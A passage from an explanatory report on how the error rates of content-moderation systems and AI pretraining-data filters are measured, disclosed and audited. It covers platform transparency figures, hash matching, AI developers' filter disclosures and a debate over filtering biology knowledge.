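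Meta made fewer mistakes, but it also removed less content in many policy areas, so its classifiers did not necessarily improve. A company that removes half as much content with the same precision makes half as many wrongful removals.

Precision is more informative here, and Meta began publishing global figures for it later that year. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers relabel a sample of removed items. Two people may check the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first results, which were over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

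About one in ten of Meta's removals was therefore still wrong. Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures are correct, but the second is much smaller because it is a share of all posts, and Meta removes less than 1% of them.

A single precision figure can also hide a much higher error rate in one policy area. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of items of Facebook spam per quarter, but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company therefore measures precision separately for each kind of harm before estimating the total number of wrongful removals. If, hypothetically, Meta removed 300 million items as spam with 95% precision and 5 million as incitement with 60% precision, overall precision would be 94%, even though two in five incitement removals were wrong.

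Averages over time can also hide brief spikes in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025.

Higher thresholds should let more prohibited material through. Meta reports that prevalence stayed about the same in most areas, but violent and graphic content on Facebook is an exception.

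| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More such content shared, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new reviewer training and procedures |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half. Meta attributes only part of the increase to the higher thresholds, and the published figures do not show how large a part. The change in reviewer training makes this harder to estimate, because it changed how prevalence was measured partway through the period.

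However, one type of error can fall without the other rising. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the drop to large language models that caught more of this content. Overall precision did not fall noticeably over the same period.

### Why appeals undercount mistakes

Before platforms published precision figures, the main public evidence about wrongful removals came from appeals. In the last quarter of 2019, YouTube removed 5.9 million videos, users appealed 109,000 of the removals, and YouTube restored 24,000 videos (Tubefilter, 2020). YouTube later revised the number restored because of reporting errors. In a more recent quarter, probably the last of 2024, Google counted 9,456,987 removals, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 restored videos.

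| | Q4 2019 | Probably Q4 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Removals that users appealed | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 22% | 15% |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The bottom row would be the error rate only if every user whose video was wrongly removed appealed and won. If videos nobody appealed were wrongly removed as often as appealed videos, the error rates would be 22% and 15%. The true rates are probably between these figures and the bottom row, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. This range is very wide, and appeals data alone cannot narrow it.

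Many people with a good case never appeal. They may have abandoned the account, missed the notice or decided that one video was not worth the trouble. YouTube gives users 30 days to appeal and does not accept appeals against removals on privacy grounds. Meta excludes cases with extreme safety concerns from appeal, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. The person who reviews an appeal can also repeat the original mistake.

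Some reversals do not correct a mistake. Meta also restores content when circumstances change, and a user may supply information that the first reviewer did not have.

Success rates also depend on who has a reason to complain. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 decisions after complaints from users in the EU and upheld 193,764, a reversal rate of 56%. Most of the reversals concerned limits on the money a video could earn. Creators with income at stake have a strong reason to contest a decision, so these complaints are weak evidence of how often YouTube wrongly removes a video.

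Appeals reveal even less about misses, because a person who sees a prohibited video can scroll past it without reporting it. Of the 489,532 complaints YouTube received from EU users in those six months, only 5,782 were about its refusal to remove something.

In 2020, the pandemic kept YouTube's moderators out of the offices where they reviewed videos, so the company relied more on software, knowing that it would remove more harmless videos. According to The Verge, appeals rose from 166,000 in the first quarter to more than 325,000 in the second, and the number of restored videos rose from about 41,000 to more than 160,000. The success rate of appeals therefore rose from about 25% to 49%, although some of the restored videos came from appeals in an earlier quarter. Such a large increase is good evidence that the software was making more mistakes, but it doesn't show how many.

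The violative view rate barely changed, from 0.17–0.20% to 0.18–0.21%. The extra removals may still have helped, because viewers might have seen far more prohibited material if YouTube had lost most of its moderators and not replaced them with software. The shortage of reviewers also disrupted measurement of the rate for about two weeks in each quarter.

Platforms in the EU reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) puts this at about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested. Users whose appeals fail can take the dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts complaints about both kinds of error, including potentially prohibited content that a platform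 left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish reports on their moderation. According to the European Commission, these reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. Early reports were hard to compare, so the Commission introduced a common template. The first reports to use it covered the second half of 2025.

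Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined these reports for eight large platforms. The table shows the error measures that the platforms gave for their automated systems. The last column is not in the reports. It is the share of tested items that must have broken the rules if a platform's three figures all came from one test:

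share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Very small |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Very small |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
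| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user videos | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

At TikTok, X and Pinterest, most of the tested items seem to have broken the rules, a much higher share than on the platforms themselves. The most likely explanation is that the companies tested their systems mainly on posts that someone had already flagged or removed. If so, their recall figures leave out violations that nobody noticed, and Facebook's 52% may simply come from a harder test. The web pages in O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist test had the same problem.

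Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures cannot all come from one test. With that precision and recall, accuracy could not be much below 89%, whatever the mix of violating and non-violating content. The three figures may be averages over different systems or countries.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% for user videos is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that automated systems detect the overwhelming majority of prohibited content on YouTube. Taken literally, the figure means that YouTube's software missed more than 99% of the prohibited videos. Its accuracy was still 98.9% because about 99% of the videos were harmless, and software that removed nothing would have scored the same. The recall figure may count only decisions that software made without human involvement, in which case it doesn't measure what YouTube as a whole misses.

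The breakdown by language was also incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language. For a filter trained mainly on English, a breakdown by language would be among the most useful figures a developer could publish.

The law also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, which researchers can check against the platforms' reports. Trujillo and colleagues found large mismatches between the two. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database contained about 170,000. X recorded nearly all its decisions in the database as made without automation and on the day users posted the content, which the researchers consider implausible.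 Legally requiring platforms to publish error rates evidently does not guarantee that the rates are usable. A similar requirement for pretraining filters would need to specify which items developers must test and how they should choose them.

### How hash matching works

Platforms can detect some prohibited material by comparing an image or video with a list of items that people have already reviewed, so they do not need a classifier to judge what it shows. YouTube uses this method, called hash matching, to block new uploads of known child sexual abuse videos and terrorist material.

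The simplest form of image matching finds exact copies. A program computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from each file. Identical files always have identical hashes, and two different files almost never share one by accident. But changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so exact matching misses a copy that someone has merely resized.

Perceptual hashing is designed to recognise such copies. PDQ, a method that Facebook released in 2019, works in three steps:

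1. **Fingerprint.** The program shrinks the image, discards the colour, and records the broad pattern of light and dark as 256 ones and zeros.
2. **Distance.** It compares this fingerprint with one on the list and counts the positions at which they differ. Two copies of a picture might differ at 10 positions, while two unrelated pictures typically differ at around 128.
3. **Threshold.** If the distance is at or below a set limit, the program reports a match. PDQ's documentation suggests a limit of 31.

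Raising the threshold finds more altered copies but also more accidental matches. Unlike in the usual trade-off, a higher threshold here flags more items.

Image matching can only recognise material that is already on its list, so its recall on new material is zero at any threshold. A platform can therefore report excellent recall on listed images while missing every image made since the list was last updated.

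Even an extremely low false positive rate per comparison can produce many false matches when the number of comparisons is enormous. Suppose a list has 1 million fingerprints and the chance of an accidental match is one in a trillion per comparison. Checking an image against the whole list then carries about a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, so a collection of 5 billion images would produce about 5,000 false matches. If the collection also contained 5,000 copies of listed images and the system found them all, precision would be only 50%.

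### Apple's second threshold

Apple's solution to this problem was to require many matches before human review. In August 2021 the company announced a system to find known child sexual abuse images among photographs that users uploaded to iCloud. The system would use one threshold to decide whether an image matched and a second to decide when Apple's reviewers could see an account's matching images, which was after about 30 matches.

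*Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021) reports that the system made three false matches in a test on 100 million harmless images. Apple assumed a much higher rate of one in a million and set the number of matches needed to flag an account so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

At Apple's assumed rate, a user with 100,000 harmless photographs would have 0.1 false matches on average. The table shows the effect of the second threshold for 100 million such users, assuming false matches are independent.

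| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging one account | Accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5 million |
| 2 | 0.47% | 468,000 |
| 3 | 0.015% | 15,500 |
| 5 | 0.000008% | 8 |

By this calculation, a threshold of eight would bring the chance below one in a trillion. But false matches may not be independent. A person who takes 20 nearly identical pictures could get 20 false matches, which would exceed a threshold of eight but not one of 30.

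The threshold increases false negatives, since a user with 29 listed images would never come to a reviewer's attention. O'Brien and colleagues use a much weaker form of the same idea when they require two blocklist terms.

Apple postponed the system within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. Its critics mostly argued that a government could demand that Apple add other kinds of image to the list, and that users would have no way to check what was on it. They were less worried about accidental matches.

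### A father's photograph

Classifiers are meant to find images that hash matching cannot, but they can also flag innocent ones, as in a case that Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in August 2022. A father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment with a doctor. His phone backed up the pictures to Google, whose software flagged them as child abuse. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that no crime had occurred, but Google refused to restore the account.

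Newspapers sometimes discuss this case alongside Apple's hash-matching design, but a classifier trained to recognise new abuse images flagged the father's pictures. He had just taken them, so they could not have been copies of anything on a list. Hash matching would almost certainly not have flagged them, and it would also have missed new pictures of real abuse.

Under Google's usual procedure, a person would have checked the pictures before the company reported them. That check failed too, probably because the nurse's request, which made the pictures innocent, was not visible in them. A stricter threshold or a closer look at the same pictures might not have helped. Documents about dual-use biology can be hard to judge for a similar reason, since a laboratory protocol may read much the same whether its author is developing a vaccine or a weapon. On YouTube, Google tries to allow for context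 by making exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material. It leaves many of these decisions to people because algorithms cannot always tell terrorist propaganda from human rights footage.

### Searching a training corpus for known images

Hash matching has also been used to find harmful images that safety filters missed in AI training data. Developers trained image generators on LAION-5B, a public collection of about 5.85 billion links to web images with captions. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled it, had used a classifier to give the entries safety scores. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched for child sexual abuse images still in the collection.

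Checking every image would have taken too long, so Thiel used the classifier's scores to select the most likely entries and sent those links to a service that compared the images with perceptual hashes of known material. Thiel also searched for images that were not on any list, in some cases with another classifier. A child protection organisation in Canada carried out the verification, so Thiel did not need to view the images. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them.

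Suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million. At a base rate that low, a classifier alone would be almost useless for deciding what to remove. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag nearly 6 million harmless images to find at most a few thousand illegal ones. The hash list allowed precise identification, at least for known images.

Thiel regarded the total as an undercount. Many links no longer worked, the lists of known images were incomplete, and the first stage excluded most images that LAION's classifier had scored low from hash matching.

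LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Working with the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, it removed 2,236 links that matched their lists or appeared among the confirmed entries in Thiel's study. About 5.5 billion links remained. LAION described the result as free of *known* links to suspected abuse material, which is the most a list-based search can establish.

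The false positives of this clean-up hardly affect a model, because even if all 2,236 removals had been mistakes, the collection would have lost less than one link in two million. Developers of filters for hazardous biology cannot rely on the same argument, since their filters remove a far larger share of the corpus. A platform can take down a video as soon as someone discovers it, but the clean-up did not remove what models already trained on the original collection had learned from the deleted images.

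### From images to text

A developer of a pretraining filter could copy the platforms' practice of sampling both what they keep and what they remove, and of reporting misses and wrongful removals separately. The developer would have to weight the sample differently. Platforms weight by views because a prohibited video that nobody watches does little harm. A model learns from whatever text it is trained on, so it may learn as much from a hazardous page that few people read as from a popular page of the same length.

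Hash matching is much harder to transfer, because there is no agreed list of hazardous texts to match against. Child protection organisations can maintain lists of illegal images because the law defines the category and the images themselves are what must be removed. In biology the hazard is information, which different documents can express in different words. A fingerprint of a hazardous paper might find copies of it, but not a lecture that explains the same method. The list would also be a guide to the most dangerous literature, so its maintainers could not let outsiders inspect it freely. Protein filters such as ESM3-open's come closer to image matching, because their developers can compare sequences with a list of known viral ones.

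Pretraining filters have no equivalent of appeals, because developers do not notify the people whose pages they remove, and some of those people would not want an AI company to use their pages anyway. YouTube's appeals figures are consistent with an error rate anywhere between 1% and 15%, but they still showed that something had changed in 2020. If a pretraining filter's wrongful removals suddenly doubled, its developer would receive no complaints that could serve as a warning.

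## What AI developers report about their own filters

Large platforms publish error rates for their moderation, though some of the figures are hard to believe. AI companies disclose much less about how they filter their language models' training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say they use filters, but their accounts of the released models described below include no threshold or error rate. The few comments on results are discouraging. OpenAI saw no clear effect from reducing its biology data, and an Anthropic researcher has argued that a filter strong enough to work would sacrifice too much useful science.

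### What the model cards disclose

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed AI developers' public statements and found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content. Google had done so in its report on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models. None of the four said precisely what it had filtered, how it had filtered it, how much it had removed or how it had evaluated the result.

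The review lists no Chinese developers, though Chinese companies may filter without reporting it. This absence matters more now than when the review was written. In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best US models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Anthropic's more recent documents are no more specific. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company released in June, Anthropic says its filtering methods included "deduplication and classification". Deduplication means deleting repeated copies, while classification could mean filtering out weapons knowledge, adult content or bad writing. For the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic refers only to "several data cleaning and filtering methods".

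It is unclear whether Anthropic has filtered weapons knowledge out of any released Claude model. Its account of testing Claude Opus 4 for biological risks in 2025 does not mention a pretraining filter. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes Anthropic's weapons filter as earlier research, and lists the company's current safeguards as refusal training and classifiers that screen requests and replies. A pretraining filter is probably not one of its main defences, though Anthropic may still use one.

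The table sets the disclosures for two released products beside those for the research models that Chen and colleagues trained at Anthropic.

| | OpenAI: gpt-oss | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic: research models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge | Not given | Knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
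| Method | Filters reused from GPT-4o; several biology datasets also cut by about half | "Classification" | Small fine-tuned classifier |
| Threshold | Not given | Not given | 0.939 |
| Share removed by the filter | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Error rates | Not given | Not given | F1 score of 0.94 on machine-written documents |
| Effect on the model | No clear drop in biology scores from halving the datasets | Not given | Lost a third of its lead over guessing on hazardous questions |

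Some secrecy is reasonable. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed, as a precaution. But they published their thresholds and the shares of documents removed, and the company behind the protein model ESM3-open published the model's scores with and without the filter. Figures like these would be of little use to an attacker.

### Half the biology data, similar biology scores

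In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it removed harmful content from the pretraining data by reusing filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. Halving a dataset removes harmless material along with the hazardous documents that a filter tries to pick out.

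To see whether the filtering had worked, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. They gave both models the same extra training to stop them refusing, since refusals would hide what the models could do. The models had similar scores on general science and mathematics tests, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, and the researchers concluded that filtering had not led to "easy wins".

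This comparison is better evidence about halving the biology data than about the filter, because Wallace and colleagues name only that reduction as the relevant difference between the two models. OpenAI had built the GPT-4o filters before it released either model, so it may have used them for both. Halving a dataset is also a weak way to remove information. If OpenAI dropped documents at random, a fact that appeared in five documents had only a 1 in 32 chance of disappearing completely.

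Other results suggest that gpt-oss retained a lot of biology knowledge. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, it did significantly better than the other open-weight models that Wallace and colleagues tested. Most of their biology tests cover harmless work, so a high score could come from hazardous documents the filter missed or from ordinary science it rightly kept.

There is no sign of widespread false positives. On HealthBench, which tests models on realistic health conversations, the larger gpt-oss model nearly matched OpenAI's stronger closed model o3 and clearly beat o4-mini. However, HealthBench would probably not detect a loss of specialised virology knowledge.

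OpenAI also judged that gpt-oss did not reach its "High" level of biological and chemical risk, even after OpenAI staff trained the model further to maximise the danger. The filter may have contributed to that result, but measuring how much would require an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

### Jerry Wei's case against filtering

Around the beginning of 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company had decided against pretraining filters as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. Wei accepted filtering's main attraction, that a model with no dangerous knowledge would be safe even if someone tricked it or stole its weights, but said Anthropic had not found a filter that achieved this with acceptable tradeoffs.

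Filters that removed only material directly about these weapons had fairly small effects on what the models could do. Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei thought further research could have improved them, but that an effective filter would probably have to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry. The model would then be much less useful to scientists, and Wei was not convinced the reduction in risk would justify that loss.

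Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research. A model that can search the web can use a paper that was filtered out of its training data. Anthropic had also tried filtering what models find on the web, but Wei said this did not give enough assurance. The company preferred classifiers that screen requests and replies, because it can update them whenever someone finds a new way around them.

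The claim about small effects conflicts less with Anthropic's published experiment than it first appears to. Chen and colleagues' filter reduced the model's lead over guessing by 2.9 percentage points, or a third. They presented this as a success, which was fair for a filter that did no visible damage elsewhere. But two thirds of the lead remained, so a company that wants its model to be of no real help with weapons would find the filter inadequate. Wei did not say whether this was one of the experiments behind the post.

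Published evidence supports the point about search. According to Wallace and colleagues, earlier OpenAI work found that web browsing substantially improves models' scores on biological risk tests. The point is also consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtered models can use hazardous text in a prompt.

Wei limited the argument to chemical and biological weapons. Wei thought filtering might make more sense for subjects with little legitimate use outside a small field, such as research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. Chen and colleagues similarly suggested removing papers that describe effective ways for an AI system to deceive its developers.

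### Kyle O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the post but thought it left out too much to change anyone's mind about filtering. Speaking only personally, O'Brien asked several questions about Anthropic's experiments:

- Did the filter use a simple blocklist or several stages?
- How much harmless knowledge close to the target did the models lose for a given drop in dangerous ability?
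- Did Anthropic replace the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or train the models on extra safe data afterwards?
- Did the tests resemble textbook questions, or did experts design them around longer practical tasks?
- Did Anthropic train models with the broadest filters, or estimate the results from simpler experiments?

The answers would help distinguish a failure of filtering in general from a failure of one filter. Poor results from a crude blocklist, for example, would be weak evidence that a careful filter would also perform poorly.

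O'Brien considered it especially important to replace the text that filters remove, and wrote that adding general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge in the *Deep Ignorance* project. The published results support this less strongly than they might seem to, because the models given replacement text were also trained on less strictly filtered data.

The *Deep Ignorance* models lost most of the target knowledge but little else that the tests measured, and they are still the best counterexample to Wei's conclusion. O'Brien acknowledged that simple filters would probably struggle to filter precisely, but argued that researchers know too little to say how precise a good filter could be.

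### A perfect classifier with the wrong target

Part of the disagreement is about where the target domain ends, which a more accurate classifier would not settle. A filter that removed every document about biological weapons and nothing else would have 100% precision and recall, but the model would still be unsafe if it could work out most of what an attacker needs from ordinary microbiology.

To solve that problem, the developer has to widen the target to include ordinary microbiology. The additional removals would count as correct under the new definition, but each could deprive the model of something useful. This seems to be what Wei had in mind. Anthropic similarly warns in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that general knowledge may be too entangled with some dual-use abilities for any method to separate them cleanly.

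O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, expect improving their filters' accuracy to be "a tractable engineering problem". They may be right about obvious errors such as the basketball page and the French exercise. But they also meant to remove dual-use virology and research on viral vectors, so Wei might consider their filter broad. In that case, they and Wei could both be right, because O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their measure of harmless biology, and virology is where a broad filter would do the most damage.

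To show how a filter's breadth affects model performance, a developer would need to publish results for at least two versions of its filter, one that targets only weapons content and one that also targets neighbouring science. For each version, it would report the effect on tests of hazardous knowledge and on separate tests of legitimate virology, immunology and chemistry.

### Small models, large models and better tests

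O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters and had little knowledge of biology even when trained on unfiltered data. Wei did not give the size of Anthropic's models. If large models can reconstruct the missing knowledge from the science left in their training data, a filter that works on a small model could fail on a much larger one.

Studies by Roland and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford found that filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones as models get larger. But the filtered models still improve in absolute terms, and a wide gap would not be very reassuring if both models were very capable.

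A more useful experiment would use one filter on the training data for models of many sizes, including some much larger than these, and report the raw scores. If the scores stayed close to chance as the models grew, that would support O'Brien. A steady rise would support Wei, even if the gap kept widening. O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study how filtering changes with scale but lacked the computing power.

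The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of models. Multiple-choice questions measure recall of facts, but Anthropic's decisions about safeguards depend partly on whether a model helps people complete long tasks. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave small groups of people without specialist training up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had a version of the model without safeguards scored 63%. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

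A pretraining filter that lowers a multiple-choice score might make no difference in such a trial, because participants and models can look things up. But it could make more difference than expected if a model needs background knowledge to tell which search results are correct. Researchers could test this by running the trial with filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, each with and without web search. If the two versions were equally helpful with search, Wei's doubts would be justified for any product that includes search. If the filtered version were still much less helpful with search, memory would matter more than Wei expects.

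### Open weights and other people's models

Wei's preferred alternative works only if the company runs the model itself, because people who download a model can run it without a classifier that screens requests. O'Brien accepted that developers can reasonably debate the drawbacks of filtering for closed models, which have other safeguards, but argued that open-weight models need some way to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start.

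In a July 2026 post published by Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open-weight models. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and mentioned training dangerous knowledge into removable parts of a model as a promising approach.

Closed models might also benefit from a filter. O'Brien and colleagues argue that classifiers on requests are unlikely to stop every attack, so it would help if the model had less harmful information to reveal. How much it would help depends on how often attacks get through and how much useful information attackers then obtain. A company could measure this by running identical attacks on a filtered and an unfiltered model, both protected by the same classifiers, and publish the results. If almost nothing got through in either case, the filter would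 be hard to justify given the science it removes.

For open-weight models, the benefit of filtering also depends on what else people can download. Wallace and colleagues found that on most of their biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. An attacker could choose the most knowledgeable model available. If only one developer filters, it therefore still loses harmless data to false positives but may reduce the overall risk only slightly. The benefit is larger if its unfiltered model would have been the most capable one available, or if other leading developers filter too. Regular biology test results for the leading open-weight models, including Chinese ones, would show which situation a developer is in.

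### A fuller model for vetted scientists

O'Brien also proposed a way to keep the lost science available. A developer would pretrain one base model on filtered data, then make two models from it. The first, a general model, would go to the public after the usual post-training. The developer would train the second on the removed documents and other sensitive material before post-training, and only registered users such as biologists could use that model. O'Brien guessed that the general model would be enough for more than 99% of users.

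The main objection to building separate models for different users is cost. Roland and colleagues call this approach a "gold standard" for controlling access, but consider training and running the models prohibitively expensive. O'Brien's version avoids much of the training cost because both models share the same pretraining, but the developer would still have to post-train, test and run two models.

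Roland and colleagues tested something similar as a comparison for their own method of removable modules. They took a filtered model with 800 million parameters and trained small sets of extra weights on the subjects the filter had removed. With its extra weights attached, the model did better on a removed subject than a model pretrained with that subject included. Without them, it did nearly as poorly on the subject as a model that had never trained on it, and its general performance stayed close to the unfiltered model's.

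Attaching the extra weights for all four subjects at once made the model worse at everything, which would be a problem for a scientist who needed several of the subjects. The removable modules did not have this problem, and one training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations. Anthropic has not used the modules in any Claude model and says it may never use them. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, which is only loosely related to how well they would help a virologist.

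A simpler option is to keep a single filtered model and let trusted users connect it to a restricted library. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this because their filtered models could use information supplied in a prompt even when they had never learned it. A model's ability to search weakens filtering as a safeguard, but here it would help legitimate users. This approach would probably work better for looking up a known result than for research that requires a deep understanding of the subject.

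Anthropic already offers different levels of access to models with the same knowledge. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5, which is for the general public, has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. At release, Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners that defend important software, so the company already checks some of its users. Filtering the public model's pretraining data would add protection if someone got past Fable 5's safeguards, because the model would lack the knowledge they were looking for.

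As with restricted biological data, false positives would do less harm, because approved scientists could use the fuller model. False negatives would remain in both versions. The arrangement would depend on good vetting. If a service had 100 million users and the public model did not meet the needs of 1% of them, a million people might need to apply. The actual share could be far smaller, and a developer could estimate it from the questions people already ask.

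The same figures would help with the disagreement between Wei and O'Brien about the value of lost science. The two differ partly because Wei considers the benefits of biological research to society, while O'Brien considers how few users need the most sensitive knowledge. A few thousand virologists could account for a large share of those benefits. A developer could ask such specialists to use filtered and unfiltered models in their normal work, without telling them which was which, and publish how much the filter slowed them down. The test would need to include people unlikely to seek special access, such as the staff of a county laboratory confirming a measles outbreak.

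## How each kind of error can be audited

An auditor can estimate both of a filter's error rates by drawing random samples and asking experts to label them. Lawyers do something similar in large US lawsuits, where each side has to hand over its relevant documents and often uses search terms or software to find them among millions of others. The lawyers need to know how many irrelevant documents the search picked up and how many relevant ones it missed. The same arithmetic works for a pretraining filter, but hazardous documents are so rare in a corpus that measuring the misses takes far more labelling.

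### Sampling the removed documents

To estimate precision, experts label a random sample of what the filter removed. In guidelines for lawyers published in 2023, The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, the standard sample is 400 documents. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the hazardous share of the sample and n is the number of labels. The margin is widest when p is one half, and 400 labels then give 4.9 percentage points. If the precision were 11%, as Llama's labels suggest for O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, the margin would be about 3 points.

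The size of the removed set hardly matters, so 400 labels work as well for 34 million documents as for 40,000. At ten minutes a document, labeling them would take one specialist less than 70 hours. No developer has published such a figure for a text filter, and the labor required is too small to explain why.

An auditor can also use precision to estimate the false positive rate. O'Brien and colleagues' filter with the 0.5 threshold removed about 3.9 million of 410 million documents. Suppose experts reviewed a sample of 400 removed documents and found that 60% were hazardous. The filter would then have removed about 1.5 million harmless documents, give or take 200,000, for a false positive rate of roughly 0.4%. The auditor can make this estimate without an exact count of the hazardous documents in the corpus because nearly all of it is harmless.

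### One subject and one language at a time

A filter's overall false positive rate can be low even when it removes much of a small field. The filter in the earlier example removed 1% of its corpus but 40% of the virology. A random sample of 400 documents from that whole corpus would contain about two on virology. To measure the false positive rate for virology, an auditor would have to sort the unfiltered corpus by subject and sample 400 virology documents. About 392 would be harmless, and the filter would have removed about 153 of those, a rate of 39% with a margin of error of about 5 points.

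Each subject or language needs its own sample to reach that margin. Covering the 24 official EU languages would take 9,600 labels from experts who can judge, for example, a virology paper in Estonian or Maltese. A developer could start with the subjects closest to the target and the languages least represented in its classifier's training data.

The Future Society/IEEE give a method for combining samples from different groups. The auditor estimates the number of relevant documents in each group and adds up the estimates, then uses the sum of their variances to calculate the margin of error for the total. A developer could therefore use the same labels to publish both an overall rate and a rate for each group, as long as it weights each group by its true size in the overall rate.

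### Sampling the kept documents

To estimate false negatives, experts have to look for hazardous documents among the ones the filter kept. Lawyers call this elusion testing. The law firm Sidley describes it as reviewing a random sample of the "null set", the documents that the search terms did not match or that reviewers judged irrelevant. Platforms estimate the prevalence of prohibited posts in much the same way.

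If experts label 3,000 kept documents and find nothing hazardous, up to about 0.1% of the kept documents could still be hazardous, at 95% confidence. If a share p were hazardous, the chance of drawing 3,000 harmless documents in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of labels gives about the same limit. In a corpus of 410 million documents, 0.1% is 410,000 misses.

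Whether that is a good result depends on how many hazardous documents the filter caught. If it caught 3.9 million, the rough estimate for O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, recall would be at least 90%. If it caught 402,000, as in the earlier example with a base rate of 0.1%, recall could be as low as 49%.

To show that a filter had missed no more than the 8,200 hazardous documents assumed in that worked example, experts would have to label about 150,000 kept documents without finding a hazardous one. At ten minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. The legal guidelines ask for 6,000 labels when lawyers check a set of search terms, which is enough to detect relevant documents if they make up at least one in 2,000 of the discarded set. The Future Society/IEEE accept that when relevant documents are extremely rare, there may be no affordable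 sample that gives a useful margin of error, and that lawyers then need other evidence.

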